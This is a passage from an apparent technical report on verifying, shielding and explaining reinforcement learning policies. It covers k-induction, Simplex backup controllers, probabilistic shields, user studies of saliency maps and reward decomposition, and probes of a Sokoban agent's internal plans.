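Reachability analysis starts from a set of possible positions and calculates every position the vehicle could be in after one step, then after two, and so on. If the vehicle starts between 1 and 4 metres from the wall, it ends its first step between 1 and 2.5 metres away. Interval arithmetic gives a much wider range, from −0.5 to 4 metres, because it subtracts any move between 0 and 1.5 metres from any starting distance between 1 and 4 metres. That range includes a crash that cannot happen. Such errors grow with every step, and engineers have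 to split the range into smaller and smaller pieces to limit them.

This kind of analysis usually stops after a fixed number of steps. A proof that covers any number of steps needs a different argument, such as induction. In the example, every position between 1 and 4 metres leads to another position in that range, so once inside it, the vehicle never leaves and never hits the wall.

Simple induction often fails because it has to allow for situations that never arise. For example, a vehicle 10 centimetres from the wall at full speed hasn't crashed yet, but it will at the next step. A variant called k-induction helps by considering $k$ steps in a row instead of one. Engineers first prove that the vehicle is safe for its first $k$ steps, then prove that any $k$ safe steps in a row lead to another safe one. If no safe approach of $k$ steps could have brought the vehicle to that spot at that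 speed, the proof no longer has to allow for it. In 2021, Guy Amir and colleagues used k-induction on reinforcement learning policies for managing communication networks.

Control engineers have two other tools for the same purpose. A barrier certificate is a function that is zero or negative at every starting position, positive at every unsafe one, and never becomes positive as the system runs. For the vehicle, $B(d) = 1 - d$ works because it is at most 0 when $d$ is at least 1, it is 1 or more at the wall, and each step halves it, so it never changes sign. Engineers use a Lyapunov function to prove that a system settles where it should. This function is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step. Here $V(d) = d - 1$ halves at each step, so the vehicle keeps getting closer to a point 1 metre from the wall.

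These functions are hard to find by hand for a real machine, so researchers train a second neural network to serve as the certificate and then have to verify that network too. In the 2026 competition, 6 of 12 such safety certificates were invalid, so each one needs to be checked before anyone relies on it. Another set of 80 queries concerned the stability of a simulated quadrotor drone. Two programs settled all 80, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. No other program proved any, even though the network had only 275 parameters.

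Proving properties of policies with memory is even harder, because their actions depend on what has happened so far as well as on the current readings. Marzari and colleagues point out that existing methods either consider histories that could never occur or become unmanageably slow.

### What a proof leaves out

A proof covers the property as written, which may not be the intended one. For example, a delivery vehicle that never moves would pass the test from the start of this section, because it never drives both wheels forward.

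Experts also make mistakes when they write properties. Marzari and colleagues' survey defines a property by its unsafe outputs, then gives an example in which the robot must not drive at an obstacle. But the example's formula describes the outputs in which turning scores higher than going forward, which are the safe ones. A verifier using this formula would report a fault whenever the robot turned away.

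One ACAS Xu property required that carrying on never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft is far away and slower. Reluplex found violations in 35 networks, and the team then decided that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. They may well have been right, but a supplier that can drop a property after failing it can pass any verification. A certifier should therefore agree the list of properties beforehand and ask for a written reason for every change.

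A closed-loop proof also depends on its description of the world. The drone queries use a small neural network that approximates how a quadrotor flies, so the proofs are about that approximation. Gusts, worn propellers and changing loads affect how a real quadrotor flies. Engineers can allow for some of these effects by proving the property for a range of possible responses, but a wider range makes the proof harder and may make the property false.

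Cameras are a more basic obstacle because nobody can write down which combinations of pixel values show a pedestrian. Engineers usually settle for proving that small changes to particular pictures don't alter the output. One competition benchmark instead uses a second network to simulate the camera for a controller that keeps a taxiing aircraft on its centre line. This network generates the picture from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that stand for the surroundings, so the verifier handles four inputs instead of a whole image. Nine programs settled all 60 queries. But the proofs cover only pictures that the second network can generate, so they don't cover a snowy taxiway if that network's training pictures contained no snow.

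### Whether a proof makes explanation unnecessary

Katz and colleagues thought that people could never reason about large networks by hand, and concluded that verification had to be automatic. On this view, a certifier who has a proof that the policy never steers toward an obstacle gains nothing from an explanation of why it doesn't. Maya Krishnan's argument about interpretability supports this view, since a proof directly achieves what interpretability is meant to achieve. Supporters of interpretable policies reply that somebody still has to understand the policy well enough to know what to prove.

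When engineers can fully state a property in terms of sensor measurements, a proof is better evidence than any explanation, because an explanation can be plausible but false. However, a proof does not help with faults that nobody has thought of. For example, proving that the CoinRun agent never runs into an obstacle would not have shown that it ignored the coin. When an ACAS Xu property failed verification, the team still needed an explanation, because they could not decide whether the violations mattered until they knew what caused them.

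Verification and explanation can also support each other. A counterexample gives engineers a concrete case to investigate. Vinzent and colleagues designed a verification method that groups similar situations and links them in a graph, and Saulières lists it among explanation methods. Other researchers are trying to build proofs from what they have learned about a network's internal parts.

An adopter should ask for proofs of the few properties whose failure would cause serious harm, and for other evidence about the rest of the policy's behavior. After an accident, investigators could conclude from a valid proof that either one of its assumptions was false or the harm lay outside the proven property. They would still have to find out which, and why the policy acted as it did.

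## Blocking unsafe actions while the policy runs

When engineers cannot prove that a network never picks a dangerous action, they can check each action before the machine carries it out. The policy stays opaque but works within limits that people can understand. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends such checks as a practical complement to testing and proof, especially where complete verification is infeasible. However, a check can miss an action that looks harmless but makes an accident unavoidable several steps later.

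### A trusted controller in reserve

Engineers used this approach with complicated software long before deep reinforcement learning, in an arrangement called Simplex. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) introduces it with two sorting programs, a slow one that engineers have verified and a fast one that is too complicated to verify. A small checker lets the fast program rearrange a list but not add, delete or change any item, and then confirms that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct.

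Controllers are harder to guard because often nobody can tell whether a single command is correct. Simplex instead checks whether the command would leave the machine in a state the simple controller could still recover from. Sha gives the real example of the Boeing 777, which has a complex normal controller and a backup that uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions the backup can handle.

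In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) applied the arrangement to neural networks that balance a pendulum and drive a small rover. They ran the network separately from the monitor and the backup, so a fault or cyberattack on the network's side could not disable the other two. For the pendulum, they calculated the region from which the backup can restore balance. The rover's surroundings were too hard to describe in equations, so its monitor enforced simpler limits, such as a minimum distance from obstacles.

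The main challenge is deciding when to switch to the backup, according to *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022). If the monitor switches too late, the backup cannot prevent the accident, and if it switches too early, the machine loses performance because the backup is usually worse at the task. Switching back is also risky, since alternating between two controllers can make a machine unstable. In the traditional design, the backup keeps control for good. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) returns control to the network and retrains it while the system is in use.

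### Shields

A shield blocks individual actions and leaves the policy to choose among the rest. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two kinds. One comes before the policy and gives it a list of permitted actions, and the other comes after the policy and replaces an action only if it is unsafe. The second kind works with a finished policy without changing it.

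One of their examples is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, and up to 1 litre a second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. Opening it at 95 litres would break no rule at that moment, but 6 litres could flow in before the valve may close again. The shield therefore blocks opening the valve above 93 litres. Below 4 litres, it keeps the valve open, because 3 litres could flow out before a closed valve may open again.

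A computer works out these limits by treating the problem as a game between the controller and its environment. It finds every situation from which the environment could force a failure, and the shield blocks any action that might lead to such a situation. For the water tank, the game has 602 states and the calculation takes less than a second. Alshiekh and colleagues proved that, if the environment behaves as described, such a shield prevents every violation of the safety rule and blocks only actions that could lead to one.

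The shield has to stay in place after training. In one version of shielding, training gives an unsafe proposal the reward of the safe action that replaced it, so the policy never learns to avoid the unsafe one. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) warns that an agent may depend on its safety filter and perform badly without it. Approval should therefore cover the policy and the shield together.

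### Calculating the risk of an action

The water-tank shield forbids any action that could lead to failure. On a slippery floor, that might rule out almost every movement. Probabilistic shields instead calculate how likely a failure is and allow actions with a low enough risk.

Suppose the safety rule has to hold for the next $h$ steps. A state that already breaks the rule has a risk of 1, and any other state has a risk of 0 once no steps remain. In all other cases,

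$$\text{risk}(s,a,h) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\text{risk}(s',h-1), \qquad \text{risk}(s,h) = \min_a \text{risk}(s,a,h).$$

The first formula defines the risk of action $a$ as the average risk of the states $s'$ it can lead to, weighted by the probability of reaching each one. The second defines the risk of a state as the risk of its safest action. The risk of an action is therefore the risk that remains if the agent makes the safest possible choices afterwards.

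Take a turn that leads with probability 0.9 to a state of risk 0.01, and with probability 0.1 to a state of risk 0.5. Its risk is

$$0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.059.$$

A shield with a threshold of 0.05 blocks the turn, and one with a threshold of 0.1 allows it.

A fixed threshold may block every action in some situations. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) avoids this by comparing each action with the safest one available. Its shield allows an action if its risk, multiplied by a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1, is no greater than the safest action's risk. With $\delta = 0.5$, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest. The shield would then allow the turn above if the safest action had a risk of 0.03, but not if that risk were 0.02.

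Neither kind of threshold limits the total risk of a journey, because the policy may not make the safest choices after an allowed action. Suppose an action has a 5% chance of causing a crash and otherwise leaves the vehicle somewhere it could stay safe. A shield with a threshold of 0.05 allows it. If the policy takes such an action 20 times on one journey, the chance of a crash is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%.

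*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield can always keep the total risk within a limit without interfering with some policy that respects the limit. Suppose a vehicle enters one of two corridors at random, with equal probability. In each, driving slowly is safe and driving fast always ends in a crash. The limit on crashes is 50%, so a policy may drive fast in one corridor but not in both. If the policy picks "fast" in the left corridor, the shield cannot determine what it would have done in the right one. Blocking the action may interfere with a policy that drives fast only in the left corridor. If the shield allows the action, it must block "fast" in the right corridor, which interferes with a policy that drives fast only there.

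Heck and colleagues therefore build shields that settle in advance which risky actions to allow, using records of what an agent tends to do. They compared them with classical shields, which allow no avoidable risk, and with threshold shields, which block an action if its risk exceeds that of the safest one by a set amount. These are their results for two agents trained without regard to safety:

| Shield | Power management, limit 1%: chance of failure | Actions allowed | Drone delivery, limit 20%: chance of failure | Actions allowed |
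|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 0% | 77% | 0% | 21% |
| Threshold | 47.9% | about 100% | 24.0% | about 100% |
| Built from records | 1.0% | 79% | 20.0% | 66% |

An adopter told that a shield has a "5% threshold" should ask whether that applies to each action or to the whole mission.

### Making the shield readable

A shield is usually a table that lists the permitted actions for every state, and such a table can be as hard to understand as the policy. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, turn it into small decision trees. They use a fixed risk threshold and sort states into four categories:

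- Safe: every action is within the threshold, so the shield allows them all.
- Critical: some actions are within the threshold and others are not.
- Dangerous: no action is within the threshold, but nothing has gone wrong yet. The shield allows only the least risky action.
- Unsafe: the safety rule is already broken.

They then give explanations at three levels. In their example, a vehicle is at position 3, an object is at position 7, and an operator asks why the vehicle may not keep its speed. The Level 1 tree sorts states into the four categories and shows that this state is critical because the distance to the object, 4 metres, is between 3 and 10. The Level 2 tree covers the states that share an end point in the first tree and shows which actions are allowed. Here only braking is allowed, because the distance is below 5 metres. Beyond that, the vehicle could also keep its speed. Level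 3 shows that if the vehicle kept its speed, it would reach position 5 at the next step, and from there even braking would lead to a collision within two more steps.

When outcomes are uncertain, Level 3 collects the most likely paths to failure until their combined probability exceeds the threshold. One test problem, Frozen Lake, is a grid with holes where each move has a 5% chance of going in the wrong direction. At one square, the paths leading from a move north to a hole had a combined probability of 0.08, just over the threshold of 0.075.

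The team generated Frozen Lake grids from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50 squares, on which the trees were several orders of magnitude smaller than the shields. They also tested a car that must keep 20 metres from other vehicles on a highway, and an aircraft that must stay close to the centre line while taxiing. In both tests, the shield allowed no risk.

| Task | Entries in the shield | Nodes in a single tree | Nodes in the Level 1 tree | Average nodes in a Level 2 tree |
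|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, 2 lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Highway, 2 lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Highway, 3 lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Highway, 3 lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Taxiing | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |
| Taxiing on slippery ground | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 |

Splitting the explanation into levels helps most in the largest task, where a reader with a question about one situation needs two trees of around 50 nodes instead of one with 555. Checking the whole shield still requires reading every Level 2 tree, and some are larger than average, including one with 81 nodes in the two-lane task with variable speed.

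The Level 1 trees classify every state exactly as the shield's risk calculation does, an advantage over explaining a network with a distilled tree. But the trees are small partly because Rieder and colleagues wrote some of the questions themselves, such as how much distance would remain if the car accelerated. They say one more question of this kind would greatly shrink the tree for the largest task. Trees grew when holes covered about 20% of the Frozen Lake grid. The researchers measured only the size of the trees and left a user study for later, so it is still unknown whether people understand the explanations.

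### Where shields fail

A shield's guarantee depends on how accurate its model of the world is. In the largest highway task, even though the shield allowed no risk, the car crashed a few times during training because the model was slightly inaccurate. A Level 3 explanation would repeat the error because it comes from the same model.

Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of their method is that it needs a model of the environment, but argue that this is unavoidable because nobody could otherwise know which actions are unsafe. The model can be rough as long as it includes everything the environment might do. Probabilistic shields also need the model's probabilities to be accurate. Jansen and colleagues estimated these from the other agents' behavior, and *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that also learns the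 model instead of assuming it. Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues used the Atari emulator itself to look a limited number of steps ahead. They wrote 42 safety properties for 31 games, found that the best agents of the time violated most of them, and made the agents safer with a shield.

The shield also needs the current state of the world as input. Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shield on Seaquest, a submarine game. The agent received only the screen image, but the shield read the submarine's depth and oxygen directly from the simulator. A shield for a car that steers by camera would depend on an object detector for this kind of information, as a readable policy does.

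Computing a shield gets harder very quickly as the number of states grows. Jansen and colleagues' version of Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts, has about 10⁵⁰ states. Ignoring which dots remain, which makes no difference to safety, cut this to about 10¹². Although they also looked only ten steps ahead and treated each ghost separately, computing the shield for the largest maze still took about six hours on one processor. In a small maze with one ghost, the shield raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84%. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, the agent won no games with or without the shield. The shield improved its score, but looking ten steps ahead was not enough to keep the ghosts from surrounding the player.

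Engineers could not build a table covering every combination of sensor readings and wheel speeds for the delivery vehicle. They would have to reduce the problem to a few quantities, such as speed and distance to the obstacle, and show that leaving out the others would not be dangerous.

Shields can also be too cautious, as the classical shield was in the drone task, and the evidence on how much this reduces performance is mixed. Agents with shields did at least as well as those without in all of Alshiekh and colleagues' experiments. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that filtering need not reduce the performance an agent finally reaches. But it compares the agent with the best policy that obeys the same limits, so a badly drawn limit can still reduce performance. Jansen and colleagues suggest loosening the shield whenever the agent stops making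 progress. This is reasonable in Pac-Man, but a certifier should be wary of it in a vehicle, which may have stopped because every way forward is dangerous.

### Whether explaining the limit can replace explaining the policy

Rieder and colleagues aim to explain only the safety-related part of an agent's behaviour and leave its other decisions to an opaque network. This trade-off is worthwhile for harms that engineers can define and model. The safety argument does not depend on what the network learned, so it still holds after retraining, and even for a policy that keeps learning in use. An investigator can also read the limit and challenge it, for example by asking why the threshold is 5 metres.

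A shield is much less useful when its rule omits the harm, because a shield, like a proof, covers only what someone specified. For example, a maximum dose for sepsis patients would still allow many doses that are wrong for a particular patient, so doctors would still need reasons for the recommended dose.

Even if people can read the safety limit that a shield enforces, the limit does not show why the policy keeps choosing actions that would break it. Suppliers should therefore record how often the shield intervenes and in which situations. If it overrides a third of a vehicle's actions, either the limit is too strict or the policy has learned very little about avoiding danger, and the developers would have to examine the policy to find out which.

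## Explaining decisions to the people who supervise the system

A shield blocks only the harms its designers listed, so in most uses a person still has to watch the policy and overrule it when something else goes wrong. Post hoc explanations are meant to help that person decide when to step in. Some help people work out why an agent failed, but there is much less evidence that they help anyone notice an error in time, and they can make people more willing to accept errors.

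### What the main methods calculate

A saliency map shows which parts of the input most affect the network's output at one moment. One way to compute it is to ask how much the output would change if each input changed very slightly. For an agent that picks the action with the highest $Q$ value, this is

$$\text{saliency}_i = \left|\frac{\partial Q_{\max}}{\partial s_i}\right|,$$

where $s_i$ is one of the inputs. Other methods blur a patch of the picture, or paint over an object, and measure how far the output moves.

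In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025) applied the formula to an agent that steers an aircraft around a no-fly zone. The zone's coordinates had the highest saliency when the aircraft was close to it, and they took this as a sign that the agent was concentrating on safety. But the zone they describe never moves, so the agent could have learned to avoid it from the aircraft's position alone.

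Shapley values show how much each input changed a network's output from what it would be with typical inputs. Suppose a network sets a vehicle's speed from a goal reading and an obstacle reading. It outputs 0.2 when both readings are replaced by average ones, 0.8 with only the real goal reading, 0.1 with only the real obstacle reading, and 0.3 with both. Adding the goal reading first raises the speed by 0.6, and adding it second raises it by 0.2, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.4. Adding the obstacle reading first lowers the speed by 0.1, and adding it second lowers it by 0.5, so its value is −0.3. The two values sum to 0.1, which is the whole change from 0.2 to 0.3.

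With more inputs, the calculation averages over every possible order. For the delivery vehicle's 48 readings, it would need 2⁴⁸ combinations, so programs estimate the values from a sample. Some of those combinations could never occur, such as an obstacle that only half the sensors detect.

Saliency maps and Shapley values both leave out what the agent expects to happen next. Reward decomposition includes it. The designers split the reward into types, and the network learns a separate $Q$ for each type $c$:

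$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a).$$

The agent still picks the action with the highest total, and a person can compare two actions part by part. Here is a made-up example for the delivery vehicle:

| Part of the expected return | Left turn | Right turn | Left minus right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress toward the goal | 6.0 | 7.5 | −1.5 |
| Time in unsafe zones | −0.2 | −0.4 | +0.2 |
| Collision | −0.5 | −3.0 | +2.5 |
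| Total | 5.3 | 4.1 | +1.2 |

The vehicle turns left because the lower risk of a collision outweighs the slower progress. The penalty for a collision is 10, so the network's estimate of an expected collision penalty of about 3 for a right turn implies a crash probability of about 30%, ignoring discounting. An operator who can see that the way to the right is clear would have good reason to doubt that estimate.

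The parts cover only what the reward measures, so if the reward ignores direction of travel, a vehicle that always drives in reverse would have no bar showing it. The parts also explain a choice only if the system uses the $Q$ values to choose. The delivery vehicle has a separate actor, and in CoinRun the actor and the critic had learned different goals. Bars taken from the critic could therefore show a reason that played no part in the vehicle's decision to turn.

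A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the agent to choose another action. To find one, a program searches for a situation close to the real one in which the policy picks that action. For example, the explanation might be that the vehicle would have turned right if the obstacle had been half a metre further back. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), researchers have so far applied this method to reinforcement learning only in simple settings such as grid worlds and Atari games.

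Summaries give an overview of the whole policy by showing clips of key moments. HIGHLIGHTS, which Dan Amir and Ofra Amir published in 2018, picks moments when the gap between the best and worst available $Q$ values is largest. This gap is close to the weight VIPER uses to choose training examples. If the agent has not learned that a situation is dangerous, the gap there will be small and the summary may leave it out.

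### Changing the scene to check a saliency map

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, looked at how researchers used saliency maps. They found 46 claims about agents in 11 papers, and only three of the claims came with further experimental evidence. They then tested claims of this kind by changing the game itself, so that the agent always saw a scene that could really occur.

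In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Skilled agents open a tunnel through the wall, which lets the ball reach the top layers. When the team shifted the bricks sideways, the result undermined apparent evidence from a saliency map for the popular view that agents learn to aim at tunnels. The tunnel was bright on the map, and if the view were right, the bright patch should have followed the tunnel as it moved. Instead, the patch faded when the tunnel moved left and grew stronger when the tunnel moved right. The agent may still aim at tunnels, because the team measured saliency and not where the ball went.

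Their second game, Amidar, is a little like Pac-Man. The on-screen score was often as salient as the player's own character. The team froze the displayed score, reset it, made it count down or replaced it with random numbers. The agent did worse in every case, usually because it died early. The size of the drop varied widely, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. So the map correctly showed a strange dependence on the score, but not how much harm that dependence could do.

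Enemies in Amidar also seemed to become more salient as they approached, which suggested that the agent was monitoring them. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed no such pattern, and moving the enemies closer made almost no difference to their salience. The researchers recommend using saliency maps to generate hypotheses and then testing those hypotheses.

### Understanding, predicting and catching errors

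An explanation can make people feel that they understand an agent, help them predict it, or help them catch its errors. Success at one is weak evidence of success at the others.

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, recruited 124 people at Oregon State University who had not studied computer science or AI. The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it chose one of four objects to attack. They predicted its choice at each of 14 decisions, then saw what it did. One group saw saliency maps, another saw reward bars, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither.

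At the end, the participants described how the agent made decisions. Those who had seen both the reward bars and the maps did better than those who had seen neither, a difference that accounts for about 12% of the variation in their scores. Across all four groups, seeing the bars accounted for about 5%, and seeing the maps for about 2%, which could be chance. Eight people, all of whom had seen the bars, noticed that the agent expected to be penalised for harming its own side even when it was attacking an enemy. It had learned to expect this while still making random moves, some of which hit its own side.

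However, no group got better at predicting the system's actions as the game went on. At three of the decisions, people with both explanations predicted worst and people with neither predicted best, apparently because a simple rule such as "it attacks the weakest enemy" happened to work. People with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

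Other results on prediction and learning are just as uneven:

- *CausalXRL* (2026) gave eight experienced strategy gamers diagrams of which quantities in a game influenced which others. They answered 8 of 8 questions about what would happen next correctly with the diagrams, and 4 of 8 with Shapley values. The study was too small for a statistical comparison.
- *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) compared explanations of how a team of agents works together with a baseline that described each agent separately. People predicted the team's tasks more accurately with the fuller explanations.
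- *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) compared ways of teaching people a robot's policy. With roughly 40 participants, the teaching method made no significant difference, either immediately (p = 0.53) or in a later test (p = 0.87).
- In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), saliency maps helped people predict a Pac-Man agent no better than ordinary screenshots did.

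Reward decomposition has the most consistent record on the narrower task of helping people identify an agent's preferences. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) found that it helped in both a driving game and Pac-Man. Adding HIGHLIGHTS clips did not improve on it overall.

The most encouraging studies asked people to find faults. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), 70 people watched agents fail at a task because someone had moved, blocked or removed an object. Some also saw a generated picture of the situation in which the agent would have acted correctly. This group identified the cause 64.9% of the time, compared with 26.5% for the others. The researchers had deliberately trained each agent on a single fixed layout, which probably made the difference between the actual situation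 and the generated picture unusually easy to spot.

Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, had 280 people correct an agent's moves in a small grid game. The program then offered a new policy that agreed better with the corrections but was sometimes worse overall. One group compared the old and new policies on the board they had just corrected, and judged harmful updates correctly 42.0% of the time, which is below chance. Another group compared them on a board where the two policies' scores differed most, and was right 72.7% of the time. Yet both groups were about equally satisfied with what they had seen. Choosing the more revealing board requires a score that is known to be right. If the score omits the problem, as with the reversing vehicle, the chosen board would show it only by chance.

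Satisfaction ratings were just as uninformative in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025). Explanations that participants could act on raised their scores, but in a survey afterwards participants rated these explanations no differently from placebo explanations or no explanation at all. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) complain that researchers routinely leave people out of their evaluations or ask only for their opinions. A buyer should give very little weight to a supplier's user satisfaction survey.

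Letting people ask their own questions may help more than showing them clips. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) tested a tool that searches recordings for clips matching a description, such as "starts in lane 2 and ends in lane 4". The researchers planted a fault in a simulated car, which began trying to hit other cars once it was in lane 2 with another car below it on the screen. Four of the eight graduate students who used the tool identified the exact trigger, compared with one of five who watched HIGHLIGHTS clips. These groups are too small to settle anything, but the mistakes suggest why searching might help. Four of the five HIGHLIGHTS viewers had listed the right answer beforehand, but three abandoned it because the clips gave them no way to check it.

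In all three fault-finding studies, people knew that something had gone wrong or might have. A supervisor usually doesn't.

### Trusting a wrong decision

Explanations can also lead people to accept the system's mistakes. The best evidence of this over-reliance comes from AI systems that give advice, not from reinforcement learning, but supervisors of a trained policy are probably prone to it too.

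In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people judged items with help from a model. When the model was wrong, showing its verdict with evidence and reasoning cut the odds of a correct answer to less than half their unaided level. Showing only the verdict lowered the odds less, and that drop could have been due to chance. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) found a similar effect in decisions about tutoring. Written reasoning increased over-reliance, accounting for about 9% of the variation, while highlighting relevant passages had no clear effect.

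People who feel well informed about a system may rely on it too much. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) reports that over-reliance arose partly because people felt they understood the system better and trusted it more. The EU AI Act requires that overseers be able to guard against over-reliance.

Supervisors should still get some explanation, because a doctor who sees only a recommended sepsis dose has nothing to check it against. The safer explanations are probably those that people can compare with the world, such as an estimated 30% chance of hitting an obstacle. People more easily believe a fluent paragraph of reasons, even though it is harder to check. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026), controllers spotted an agent's mistakes by using a display of the aircraft it treated as relevant, although they found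 one agent's full plans "a lot to interpret".

### When there are only seconds to decide

People are bad at watching for rare events. In an experiment published in 1948, Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps, and within half an hour they were missing more of them. A policy that rarely fails makes this worse because it leaves its supervisor with less to do. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) found that drivers who were more aware of the situation reacted sooner when the car asked them to take over. Displaying explanations might keep a supervisor alert, or it might draw their eyes away from the road.

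*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of research on drivers, reports that they took an average of 2.72 seconds to take control, with averages in individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The participants who diagnosed failing agents from generated pictures took about three and a half minutes per case. Diagnosing an agent is harder than taking the wheel, but improving the layout is still unlikely to close such a wide gap.

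While a car is driving, its supervisor needs a clear warning and a practised response. Explanations are more useful beforehand, when the supervisor is learning where the policy tends to fail, and afterwards, when investigators want to know what happened. A doctor considering a sepsis dose has minutes, so they could reasonably use a reward decomposition or a counterfactual to help them decide. Nobody can supervise the Lausanne tokamak's policy as it runs, so explanations of it can only be for engineers.

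### How to test an explanation before relying on it

An adopter can ask the supplier to run these tests, or run them with a simulator and some of the people who will supervise the system.

1. **State a claim that could turn out false.** Atrey and colleagues suggest naming what is salient, what the agent has supposedly learned from it, and what behaviour should result. "The agent is focusing on safety" fails this test. "The vehicle turned left because the obstacle was close on the right" passes.
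2. **Change the supposed cause.** Move the obstacle away and see whether the vehicle still turns left. Then move something the explanation treats as irrelevant, such as a distant unsafe zone, and check that the action stays the same. If two things normally move together, as the ball and the opponent's paddle do in Pong, change them separately. Researchers can also make such changes inside the network.
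3. **Measure fidelity.** Use the explanation to predict the policy's actions in new situations, and count how often the prediction is right, with a separate count for dangerous situations. The diagrams in *CausalXRL* predicted 86.0% of actions in the strategy game, and that figure leaves out situations where the diagram offered no cause for the action. About one prediction in seven was therefore wrong even in the favourable cases.
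4. **Plant errors and see who catches them.** Give one group of supervisors the policy's decisions with explanations and another group the same decisions without. Mix good decisions with bad ones, use the time limits of the real job, and put some of the errors after a long uneventful stretch. Count the bad decisions people accept and the good ones they reject, because an explanation that makes people suspicious of everything would catch every error.

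The last test needs more people than most studies have used. If supervisors catch 40% of errors without an explanation and the supplier hopes to raise this to 70%, each group needs about 42 people judging one case each to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. Fewer people are needed if each judges many cases, but hospitals and airlines may still struggle to spare enough staff.

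If an explanation fails the second test, the supplier should not show it to supervisors as the reason for an action. If it passes the first three tests but does not help people catch more errors, engineers may still find it useful for debugging. The adopter should then assume that supervisors will miss as many errors as they would without the explanation, and rely on limits that do not depend on supervisors.

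## Finding out what the network has learned

Moving an obstacle and watching the vehicle can show that the obstacle caused a turn, but not whether the network had already planned a route or where that route led. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for this information in the activations, the numbers that a network's units produce as it processes an input. They have found plans, targets and mistaken perceptions there, mostly in small networks that play games, but showing that they have found everything important is much harder.

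### Reading a concept and then changing it

A study usually begins with a guess about something the network keeps track of, such as the side on which the delivery vehicle will pass the obstacle. Researchers run the policy many times, record the activations $g$ at each step, and label each record with what the vehicle went on to do. They then train a probe on these records. Most probes are linear, which means that each possible answer $k$ has its own list of weights $w_k$. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the products, and gives the answer with the highest total:

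$$\text{score}_k = w_k \cdot g$$

A probe can succeed on a concept the network never computed, because the concept may be easy to read from the input. To check for this, researchers train a second probe on the raw input as a baseline. The distance to an obstacle straight ahead would fail the check, since it is one of the vehicle's 48 sensor readings and both probes could copy it. The side on which the vehicle will pass the obstacle is a better concept to test because no sensor measures it.

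The network may also compute something that has no effect on its actions. To test this, researchers add $w_k$, the probe's weights for answer $k$, to the activations, which raises the score of that answer, and watch whether the behaviour changes to match. Suppose there are two activations, $g = (1, 2)$, with weights $(2, -1)$ for "left" and $(-1, 1)$ for "right". The scores are 0 and 1, so the probe's answer is "right". Adding the weights for "left" gives $g = (3, 1)$, which changes the scores to 5 and −2 and the answer to "left". If the network uses this concept, the vehicle should now pass on the left. Any large change to the activations might disrupt the steering, so researchers also try adding random numbers of the same overall size for comparison.

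### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so a single push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that solved 97.3% of new levels. The agent has no world model (a separate component that predicts what each action will lead to), so it may have learned either to plan or to follow a large collection of habits that look like planning.

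The researchers guessed that the network would store any plan square by square, so they defined two concepts for each square. The first was the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, and the second was the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Either concept took the value "never" if the event would not happen. The network has three layers, each with 32 activations for every square, and runs through them three times before each move. The simplest probe received only one layer's 32 activations for the square it was predicting.

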